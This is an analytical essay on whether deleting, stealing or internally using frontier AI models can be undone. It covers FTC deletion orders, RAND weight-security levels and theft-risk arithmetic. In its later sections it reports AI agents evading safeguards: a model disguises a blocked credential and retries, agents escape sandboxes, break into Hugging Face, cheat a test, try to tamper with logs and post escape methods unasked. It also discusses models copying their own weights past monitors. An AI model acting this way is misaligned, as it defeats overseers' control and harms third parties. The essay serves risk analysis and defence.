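Regulators can order a company to delete a model as well as its training data because the model retains much of the data's value, and sometimes the data itself. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of memorised training text from ChatGPT. A company that had to delete only the data could keep using what it had gained from it. A fine could make up for this in principle, but regulators find it hard to work out how large it should be.

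The FTC relies heavily on companies to report their own compliance. The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that Everalbum, later renamed Paravision, had 90 days to delete its models and confirmed in its own report that it had done so. The FTC also required Rite Aid to direct third parties to delete their copies, but a company may not be able to check whether third parties comply.

Deleting a face recognition model prevents further use, but it can't undo identifications the model has already made. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave user photos to Clarifai, which makes face recognition software. Clarifai was not under a deletion order, but according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), it said in April 2026 that it had deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them. It did not respond when asked how many models there had been or how long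 they had been in use.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects that the remedy can be grossly disproportionate. He calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawful document among trillions of words would be enough to require deleting a model. Shakespeare's complete works, for example, would make up about 0.000009 percent of the text that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, but if using them had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to delete the whole model. Anyone with a small claim could then threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement far larger than the harm. *The New York Times* has already asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles.

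He accepts that the orders so far were plausibly fair, since firms such as Cambridge Analytica seem to have built their models largely from the unlawful data. For other cases he proposes a test based on how courts treat a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Judges often let the building stand and award money instead if the builder made an honest mistake and demolition would cost far more than the harm. Under his test, a court would first ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If the share was small, it would consider whether the company had knowingly broken the law, how much harm the model would go on causing, and whether a milder measure would work. Filters or further training might stop the model from producing the disputed material, though neither is fully reliable.

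Other lawyers and regulators have also had doubts about deletion orders. Christina Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, notes that litigants now seek deletion even when the harm came from how a model was used rather than how it was made, and she finds the remedy often inappropriate. In March 2026, Hughes and Whitford reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the FTC might stop ordering deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador had said that such orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

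Courts could avoid some irreversible mistakes by banning the use of a model but not ordering its deletion. US copyright law allows a judge to impound infringing articles while a case is pending, and to order their destruction only at the end. Impounding a model would stop the company from profiting from it while preserving the weights in case an appeal succeeded. This would be a poor solution for a model that revealed private information, because the data would remain at risk as long as anyone held the copy.

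## Whether creating a capable model can be undone if its weights can be stolen

A developer that deletes every copy of a model it holds has removed the model from the world only if nobody else has a copy. Theft becomes possible as soon as the weights exist, often months before anyone outside the company can use the model. The irreversible step may therefore be creating a capable model rather than releasing it. The argument has three premises:

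1. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who can read the file can copy it exactly.
2. The developer cannot be sure of keeping every copy under its control.
3. Nobody can recall a copy that has left the developer's control.

The first premise is true of any file, and a copied model works as well as the original. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights in particular. A rival would need the computing power, data and training methods that went into the model to reproduce them. A thief needs none of these, and might even be able to infer the model's architecture (the layout of the network) from the weights.

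The third premise also holds in practice. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and someone soon posted it online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. There are a few exceptions, such as the theft of an encrypted file without its key, but a developer can't count on them.

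The second premise is the doubtful one, and it depends on how likely theft is. A developer could treat creation as reversible for practical purposes if the chance of theft were one in a million a year, but not if theft were nearly certain. The conclusion should therefore be that creating a model carries some chance of becoming irreversible, possibly without the developer noticing.

### RAND's five security levels

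RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribed employees and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible for states but not for criminals.

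RAND then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where possible, logs of who has had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
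| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 is meant for attackers who may have about 1,000 specialists, several years and a budget of up to a billion dollars for a single operation. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

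A strong defence in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. RAND gives the example of a well-protected system with an extra copy of the weights stored somewhere less secure, which an attacker could steal instead.

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to reduce the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

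### The levels developers have reached

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people who want US developers to have the option of SL5 security by about 2028. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that, in May 2025, most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few were perhaps starting on SL4, and some were much further behind. This was her own estimate, since developers don't publish their level. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting unreleased models, put leading developers at roughly SL3. Both estimates are informal, but they suggest progress of about one level in a year.

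Anthropic has published more about its security than most developers. Its AI Safety Levels (ASL) are separate from RAND's security levels. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections, which include more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One control requires two people to approve any access to the weights. That month Anthropic also narrowed the standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a developer could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

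Moving beyond SL3 is slow. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to test how much they would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in such environments soon. It had not focused on physical security to match. It aims to harden its systems broadly by July 2027.

The second premise is therefore true, at least for state attackers. Developers that have reached SL3 have prepared for attacks by criminals, but a determined state could probably get past their defenses.

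### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are large, which helps the defender. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold them, so that a theft takes long enough for someone to notice. A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

| Speed limit | 2 TB of weights | The same weights compressed to 0.5 TB |
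|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

The last column matters because developers often store weights at lower precision to save memory, and a model usually loses little ability at a quarter of its original size. A developer should base its limit on the smallest version that would still be useful to a thief. The limit also works only if someone is monitoring traffic. At 10 megabits a second, a security team has time to stop the transfer if it notices unusual traffic within a day, but not if it takes a month.

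RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits on outgoing traffic. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt normal work. A rough calculation shows why they could disagree. Suppose a chatbot has a million simultaneous users and writes 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second for each, at about 4 bytes per token. The answers alone come to 1.6 gigabits a second. A company can't hold its total outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second and still run that product, so it has to control the answers separately from everything else. A research cluster that serves no customers has far less reason to send data out, so a strict limit there does much less harm. The method is therefore better suited to protecting a model before release than after.

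In 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary. It expects to lower them over time until even an attacker who had already broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces the limits through its network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware, which is harder for an intruder to change. It also found some evidence that OpenAI was taking similar steps, but less public detail about them. For training, OpenAI's block on internet access already goes further than a speed limit.

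A thief could try to disguise stolen data as ordinary answers to customers. Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. If the check works reliably, it should make this much harder.

### The chance of theft over time

A developer can treat theft as a yearly risk. Let h be the chance that someone steals the weights in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 1 − h, and the chance that nobody does for t years in a row is (1 − h)^t. The chance of at least one theft within t years is therefore

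1 − (1 − h)^t.

| Yearly chance of theft | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |

The formula assumes that the yearly chance of theft, h, stays the same, which it probably won't. If a developer improves its security so that h falls from 20 percent in the first year to 10 and then 5 percent, the chance of theft over the three years is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95), or about 32 percent. Most of that risk comes from the first year, and later security improvements can't reduce it.

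The overall chance of theft can also be high when many groups try, even if each is unlikely to succeed. RAND's scores for the 38 methods describe a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with more attackers. If ten groups each have an independent 2 percent chance in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent.

Nobody knows the value of h. The two leaks that RAND cites are little help in estimating it, because both began with copies that the developer had given to outsiders. Other incidents show that intruders can get into leading companies. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Reaching a running model is much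 less serious than taking its weights, because the company can cut off access. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents related to chip design, which suggests that insiders are also a danger.

The absence of a known theft doesn't rule out a rate of theft high enough to matter, because some thefts may never come to light. Suppose five leading developers had each kept capable models for four years, or 20 developer-years in total, without any known theft. If every theft came to light, a yearly rate of 14 percent per developer would produce such a record only about 5 percent of the time, so higher rates would be unlikely. If only half of all thefts came to light, a true rate of 28 percent would fit the record equally well. Security experts told RAND that victims never reveal the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks, and many such intrusions go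 undetected for years.

### The Fireworks breach and the Numbat upload

Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. In October 2026 intruders used stolen internal credentials to get into some of those customers' accounts. In November the company confirmed that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, described the models as incomplete weights. How useful they are to a thief depends on what is missing.

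The Fireworks breach is the clearest recent case of outsiders reaching model weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the attackers were an established criminal group out for money, so no state was needed. The weights were on a supplier's computers, where the customers who owned them could do little to protect them. It took about a month to establish what the intruders had reached. Fireworks discovered the breach on 6 October and at first, as 林 reports, found no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets.

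After the first breach was contained, a second followed on 24 October, when intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider that had been attacked the day before. The case is weak evidence about how well the largest developers protect their own models, but better evidence about companies that hold weights for others. A developer that runs its models on such companies' computers should include them in its estimate of the risk of theft.

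Checking a claimed leak can be hard too, as it was with the disputed upload known as "Numbat" in November 2026. The developer can compare the file with its own weights, but it has a commercial reason to deny a leak, and outsiders can't see the comparison. Outsiders can compare the uploaded model's answers with the product's, but similar answers prove little, because distillation also produces a model that resembles the original. The uploader may also have trained the model further, which would make even a real leak look different.

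A developer can prepare for this by training a model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase. If an uploaded model gives that reply, that is strong evidence that the weights are the developer's. The test fails if further training has removed the reply, and the developer can use it publicly only once because doing so reveals the phrase. Some claims will probably remain unresolved for now, so neither confirmed leaks nor all claimed leaks give a reliable count for estimating h.

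### Models that copy themselves

Even if nobody steals the weights, a capable model that works inside the developer's systems might copy them to computers the developer doesn't control. Thiergart argues that developers should treat their models as a new kind of insider threat, because the models may have access to internal systems and act with great autonomy. She doesn't expect any containment to indefinitely hold an AI far more capable than people, but thinks it could allow time to find better solutions.

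No developer has publicly confirmed that a model has copied its weights out in this way. The nearest known case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models were trying to solve a hacking test in a closed environment and got onto the open internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They were looking for the answers to the test, but getting out of the closed environment is also one of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself.

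Confirming afterwards that nobody copied the weights takes work. OpenAI (2026) brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done inside its own network and elsewhere. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess the models' behaviour. Checking what a model did depends on complete logs, which a model with enough access might be able to alter.

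Limits on outgoing data work equally well against an outside thief and an escaping model, because the file is the same size either way. An escaped model would also need somewhere to run. But an outside thief has to break in first, while a model that writes code for the developer is already inside and may be running in thousands of copies. A developer should therefore add the risk of escape to its estimate of h, and expect that risk to grow as it gives models more access.

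### Whether a theft would matter

A thief needs computing power to run a stolen model, which limits harms that require large amounts of output but does little to prevent others. The chips needed to run a model like DeepSeek v3 cost too much for most individuals but little for a criminal group, and both could rent them instead. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than $5 per million tokens. Someone who wants help with one biological weapon may need only a few million tokens, while a thief who wants thousands of copies hacking around the clock needs a data center.

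A thief might also publish the weights, which would give other people the same ability. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 is appropriate for current models because criminals could steal a model and its weights could then spread widely. Safety training would then offer little protection, because anyone with the weights can remove it.

Stolen models also become outdated as rivals catch up, and within months or a few years anyone may be able to download an equally capable model legally. A theft after that date gives the thief almost nothing they couldn't get anyway. The t in the formula should therefore be the shorter of the time the developer keeps the weights and the time until an equivalent is freely available. If a developer keeps a model for ten years but open models match it after one, only the first year counts. At a yearly theft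 risk of 5 percent, the relevant risk is then 5 percent instead of 40.

Whether a stolen model becomes less dangerous over time depends on the kind of harm. Software companies can fix the flaws that a model finds, so a stolen hacking model loses some of its power as defences improve. The knowledge needed to make a pathogen doesn't become outdated in the same way, and defences such as vaccines take much longer to produce. A single theft also matters less once equivalent models are widely available, but their availability doesn't make the world safer.

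Deleting a model can partly undo the decision to create it, since deletion ends the exposure if no one has taken a copy. Suppose a developer deletes a model after six months because it proves too dangerous to keep. If h is 20 percent a year, the chance that someone has already taken a copy is 1 − 0.8^0.5, or about 11 percent. That chance rises the longer the developer waits, so a later deletion undoes less of the original decision.

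A developer that decides not to create a capable model removes only a small part of the theft risk if others build comparable models anyway. Suppose five developers each hold such a model, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of theft per year. The chance that at least one model is stolen within three years is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54 percent. If one of the five decides not to create its model, the chance falls to about 46 percent. Restraint matters much more for the first developer to reach a capability, because all of the risk comes from its copy until a second developer catches up.

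These objections weaken the claim that creation is irreversible but do not defeat it. They show that the danger is greatest while a model is ahead of what others can get, and for harms that need little computing power. For an ordinary model that open alternatives will soon match, a theft would be mainly a commercial loss.

### Safety rules that start before release

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, recognised that a model could be dangerous before release, because a thief could use it to help produce weapons of mass destruction or because it could escape during internal use. The policy therefore set conditions for training a model or continuing to train it. A later version also set conditions under which Anthropic could "deploy or store a model". In *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic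 harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable.

The current version is less strict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The two differ widely for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for these models, but its own plan is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to a wider range of uses. It also recommends roughly SL4 for models that can automate AI research, where its own plan includes research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers.

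OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical, the higher one, when it could open up unprecedented new ways of causing severe harm. Under the wording quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap* in mid-2026, Critical models need extra safeguards during development, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". The rule also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. The essay criticises the rule for being vague about the extra security required, and for leaving out internal models that pose more risk than the public ones but have not clearly reached Critical. In practice, OpenAI now begins containing research models before they reach Critical.

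METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists the security of model weights among their shared elements. Most of these security rules depend on the company noticing that a model has crossed a threshold, so security also depends on when and how well the company tests its models.

### Testing a model partway through training

If exposure begins when a capability appears, developers need to test checkpoints during the run, because a test just before release comes too late. Suppose a developer tests every 30 days, needs 10 days to analyse the results, and then takes 60 days to strengthen its security. If a dangerous ability appears the day after a test, the weights could lack adequate protection for about 100 days. At a theft rate of 20 percent a year, the chance of losing them in that time is about 6 percent. Pausing the run and moving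 the checkpoint to isolated storage as soon as the results are ready would cut the exposure to about 40 days and the chance of theft to a little over 2 percent.

Sixty days is an optimistic estimate for reaching security level 4 (SL4), and RAND expects some measures for the highest level, SL5, to take years. A developer that learns mid-run that its model needs SL4 can't reach it in time. It can pause, isolate the checkpoint, delete it or accept the risk. Pausing is the easiest to reverse, so there is good reason to decide before the run which test results will trigger a pause.

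Forecasting would help more than frequent testing, since it gives the developer time to prepare. Anthropic's early policy called for a safety margin, with a warning triggered when a model's effective computing reached one-sixth of the dangerous level. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide that margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict the margin with existing techniques. It relied on observed trends and rough predictions instead. The margin is still sensible, but a developer that can't measure it should begin strengthening security earlier than its tests seem to require.

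Tests run partway through training can also underestimate a model. A checkpoint that has just finished pre-training may fail a test that it would pass after reinforcement learning, and a thief with enough computing power could do that training. Anthropic's review found that some of its own tests had left out basic ways to get the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. Testers therefore need to refine a copy of the checkpoint and remove its safety training before judging it, because a thief would do the same. The refined copy is also dangerous if stolen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that companies make many such versions for research and may never assess some of them. It recommends that they keep an inventory of every internal model and automatically check whether each one needs stronger protection.

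## Using a model inside the company

Staff at an AI company often use a new model for weeks or months before customers can. The weights stay on the company's own servers, so the company can withdraw the model almost at once. But the model also sends messages, edits programs and changes settings for staff, and the effects of these actions remain after the company withdraws it. How much remains depends on what the model could access.

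### From closed tests to everyday work

During research, OpenAI keeps its models in closed environments. Before releasing a model, it lets staff use it outside them, for example through an employee version of ChatGPT, to see how it behaves in real work. According to 日本時事新聞's account of *Managing frontier AI risk*, the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its computing infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

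| What the model can reach | What the company can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A closed test environment | Delete the environment | Almost nothing, if the isolation held |
| Conversations with staff | End the conversations | Advice that staff have already followed |
| Internal messages | Delete the model's messages | What colleagues learned from them |
| The internet | Take down posts and uploads | Copies, and whatever outsiders read |
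| Source code | Return to an earlier version | Later code that depends on the model's changes |
| Infrastructure | Close accounts and restore settings | Accounts nobody found, and deleted data that had no backup |

Two permissions that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together. A model can disclose confidential messages only if it can both read them and send information out, for example by posting on the internet, and the company can't take back a disclosure. OpenAI therefore monitors staff use especially for attempts to move data out of the company or send confidential information to unapproved destinations.

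### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model from its own staff and later brought it back. The model could work on a problem by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then allowed limited internal use under monitoring.

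The model behaved in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. Older models usually stopped and returned to the user when a security restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one session it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential, tried again, and told the user why. Controls that judge one action at a time can miss this behavior because each step may look acceptable even when the sequence is not.

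OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, which the model had done poorly.
3. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has checked it.
4. It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

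That result is encouraging, but it is the company's own account and rests on few replays of a model that doesn't behave exactly the same way each time. An attempt that the monitor missed might also have gone unnoticed during those weeks.

OpenAI could not undo everything the model had done. In an internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for shrinking the adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, which it called PowerCool. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions are to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its closed environment and then uploaded the method to GitHub.

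OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it, and the last of them needed 2,890 training steps. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the AI company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude had found the upload and built on it.

The harm was small because PowerCool is a minor improvement to a public contest. If the model had uploaded one of OpenAI's secret training methods, the company would have had the same few minutes or hours to act, and it likewise could not have taken the method back once people had read it.

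### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026, the day it found evidence that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The safeguards described in that account had not protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had deliberately left them off to measure the models' hacking ability without restrictions. The incident happened during testing, when nobody on the staff was using the models for ordinary work, which is the stage that should have the fewest lasting effects.

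The agents got out through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, and then used login credentials that people had left exposed online, along with further flaws, to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training have reached the internet without permission, and around this time a team at OpenAI notices |
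| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised package server offline |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by another route |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown party |
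| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and begins containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference with the main model involved |

Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents had run code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service, gained administrator-level control of a connected cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. The company detected and stopped the activity itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened. Control Room, which came later, would not have helped that week because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

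*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also examines the agents' behavior, drawing on the outside investigators' six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings puts the number of agents at about 1,200. The agents worked in separate closed environments but exchanged messages through a shared board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

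The companies repaired a good deal of the damage. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI made contact. JFrog, which makes the package server, worked with OpenAI on fixes. According to Willison (2026), JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight separate flaws.

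The companies could not undo the disclosures. The agents had copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one and had used outside websites and other people's accounts to store and pass on data. Identifying the attacker also took long enough that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes the questions about liability that followed, even though Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent.

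Some of what remained was inside OpenAI, where the earlier agents had left keys and code in shared storage. On 19 July, during a separate test, agents running on a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access. Switching off a model therefore isn't enough if it has created accounts or saved credentials, because another model or a human intruder can use them.

The main model may also have retained behavior from training, because OpenAI trained it while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. After OpenAI closed the original board, agents running on this model devised another one. OpenAI has not shown that training taught them to do this, but if it did, cleaning the servers would not have removed the behavior. The company would have needed to return to a checkpoint from before May or stop using the model. It stopped using the model and moved the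 checkpoints to restricted storage. By 23 July it had reported that the whole model family was shut down, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint still in use and shut that down too.

Other developers have disclosed similar events. Researchers working with Alibaba reported that an agent in training had used some of the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer. They learned of it from the company's firewall. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that testers had asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a closed environment and contact a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Companies choose what to disclose, so these reports can't show how often such events happen.

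### Code and decisions that outlast the model

Most of what a model leaves behind in a company is ordinary work, such as code. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. If a company withdraws a model because it sometimes introduces security flaws, the code the model wrote is still running.

If staff accept 500 of a model's code changes a day and the company finds a problem with the model after 60 days, it has 30,000 changes to check. At 15 minutes each, that is 7,500 hours, or about four people working for a year. If nobody labelled the model's changes and it made half of all changes, staff would have to check 60,000 to be sure of covering the model's. Another model could do much of the checking, but it might miss the same problems the first model would, especially if the company trained both on similar data.

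Restoring the code to how it was before the model arrived is rarely practical. Version control software keeps every earlier version, so the restoration takes minutes, but it would also erase 60 days of everyone else's work. Staff can easily remove a single change when it's a day old, but after two months other code may depend on it.

Decisions based on a model's work are harder to trace than code it wrote. A research team might ask a model to compare two training methods, accept its analysis and use a month of computing time on the method it recommended. Withdrawing the model doesn't recover that time. If the team recorded only its choice, people may forget that it relied on a model's analysis. Companies can reduce these problems by recording which decisions relied on a model's work and repeating the analysis for those that are still open, such as the design of the next training run.

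### Faster research

A model that speeds up AI research has a lasting effect even if all its work is correct. The company reaches new methods and better models sooner, and it keeps them after withdrawing the model that helped.

The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

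The main measure was a single score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

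These figures give a rough estimate of the progress a company would keep after withdrawing its AI systems. At twice the old pace, a company makes 12 months of progress in 6 months. AI's 80 percent share of the speed-up accounts for 4.8 of the 6 extra months. If the company then withdrew its AI systems completely, its pace would fall, but it would keep those 4.8 months. The gain would be about 1.4 months with METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the old pace, and 9.6 months with its upper figure of 3 times.

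The estimate is uncertain in other ways too. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so they may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning and have to rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern because disclosure can't be undone.

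A company could in principle give up the progress a model brings to its AI research by deleting the newer models and abandoning the methods. But its staff would still know how the methods worked, and the company would have little reason to discard progress made without obvious harm. The decision to use a model for AI research therefore deserves more scrutiny than the decision to use it for writing routine software, even if both uses have the same permissions and the logs show no problems with either.

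### Keeping internal use reversible

Companies can make internal use easier to undo with four measures, all of which they need to put in place before the model starts work.

| Measure | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Agents share credentials, find others online or exploit a flaw | Accounts nobody remembers creating, unexpected traffic, many blocked requests |
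| Complete logs | The model alters them, or staff misread them | Gaps in the record, or events that appear in only one of two logs |
| Labels on model-written code | Staff paste in code without a label, or labels disappear when someone edits the file | Few labels despite heavy use of the model |
| A review before each widening of access | Tests miss a behavior, or access grows without a review | Incidents of a kind no test covered, or permissions that no review approved |

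Restricting a model's permissions is the most direct way to limit what it leaves behind. A company can give each session only the files and tools its task needs, and credentials that expire when the session ends. At OpenAI, many research jobs shared one credential for the package server, so agents could use the server to communicate with each other without breaking into anything. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs in early July. A company's own permissions aren't a complete limit, though, because the agents also found other people's credentials on the public internet.

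Logs are most useful when they are stored on systems the model can't reach, so it can't change them. A second record kept by somebody else is even better. OpenAI connected its own incident to Hugging Face's partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. But complete logs don't help if nobody acts on them. The 27 June alert led staff to the message board and the test that was using it, and they still let the test continue.

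Labeling model-written code takes almost no effort if the coding tool does it automatically, but it is very hard to do later. A company can check the labels by taking a random sample of code changes each month and asking the people who submitted them whether a model wrote any part.

Reviews differ in that they take place before the model has had any lasting effects. Under arrangements OpenAI published in November 2026, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Both reviews assess the safeguards as well as the model. Before staff use, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect misbehavior. Some of these tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of earlier coding sessions to see what the new model does.

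According to 日本時事新聞, once staff have access, OpenAI monitors all inference by its frontier models and applies the same filters it uses for the public to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. For coding work, staff normally have to use a tool that flags potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user. The company reviews the alerts from internal use before release, so that use also provides evidence for the release decision.

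The evidence from a trial depends on how many times people use the model. Suppose 20 staff each run 5 sessions a day for 30 days, or 3,000 sessions in total. If the model does something seriously wrong once in 1,000 sessions, the trial has about a 95 percent chance of revealing it. If it does so once in 100,000 sessions, the chance is only about 3 percent. When the company then gives the model to 2,000 staff who use it at the same rate, the rarer failure will happen about once every ten days. A small trial is therefore usually enough to find common failures, but the company has to keep monitoring after each expansion to catch rarer ones.

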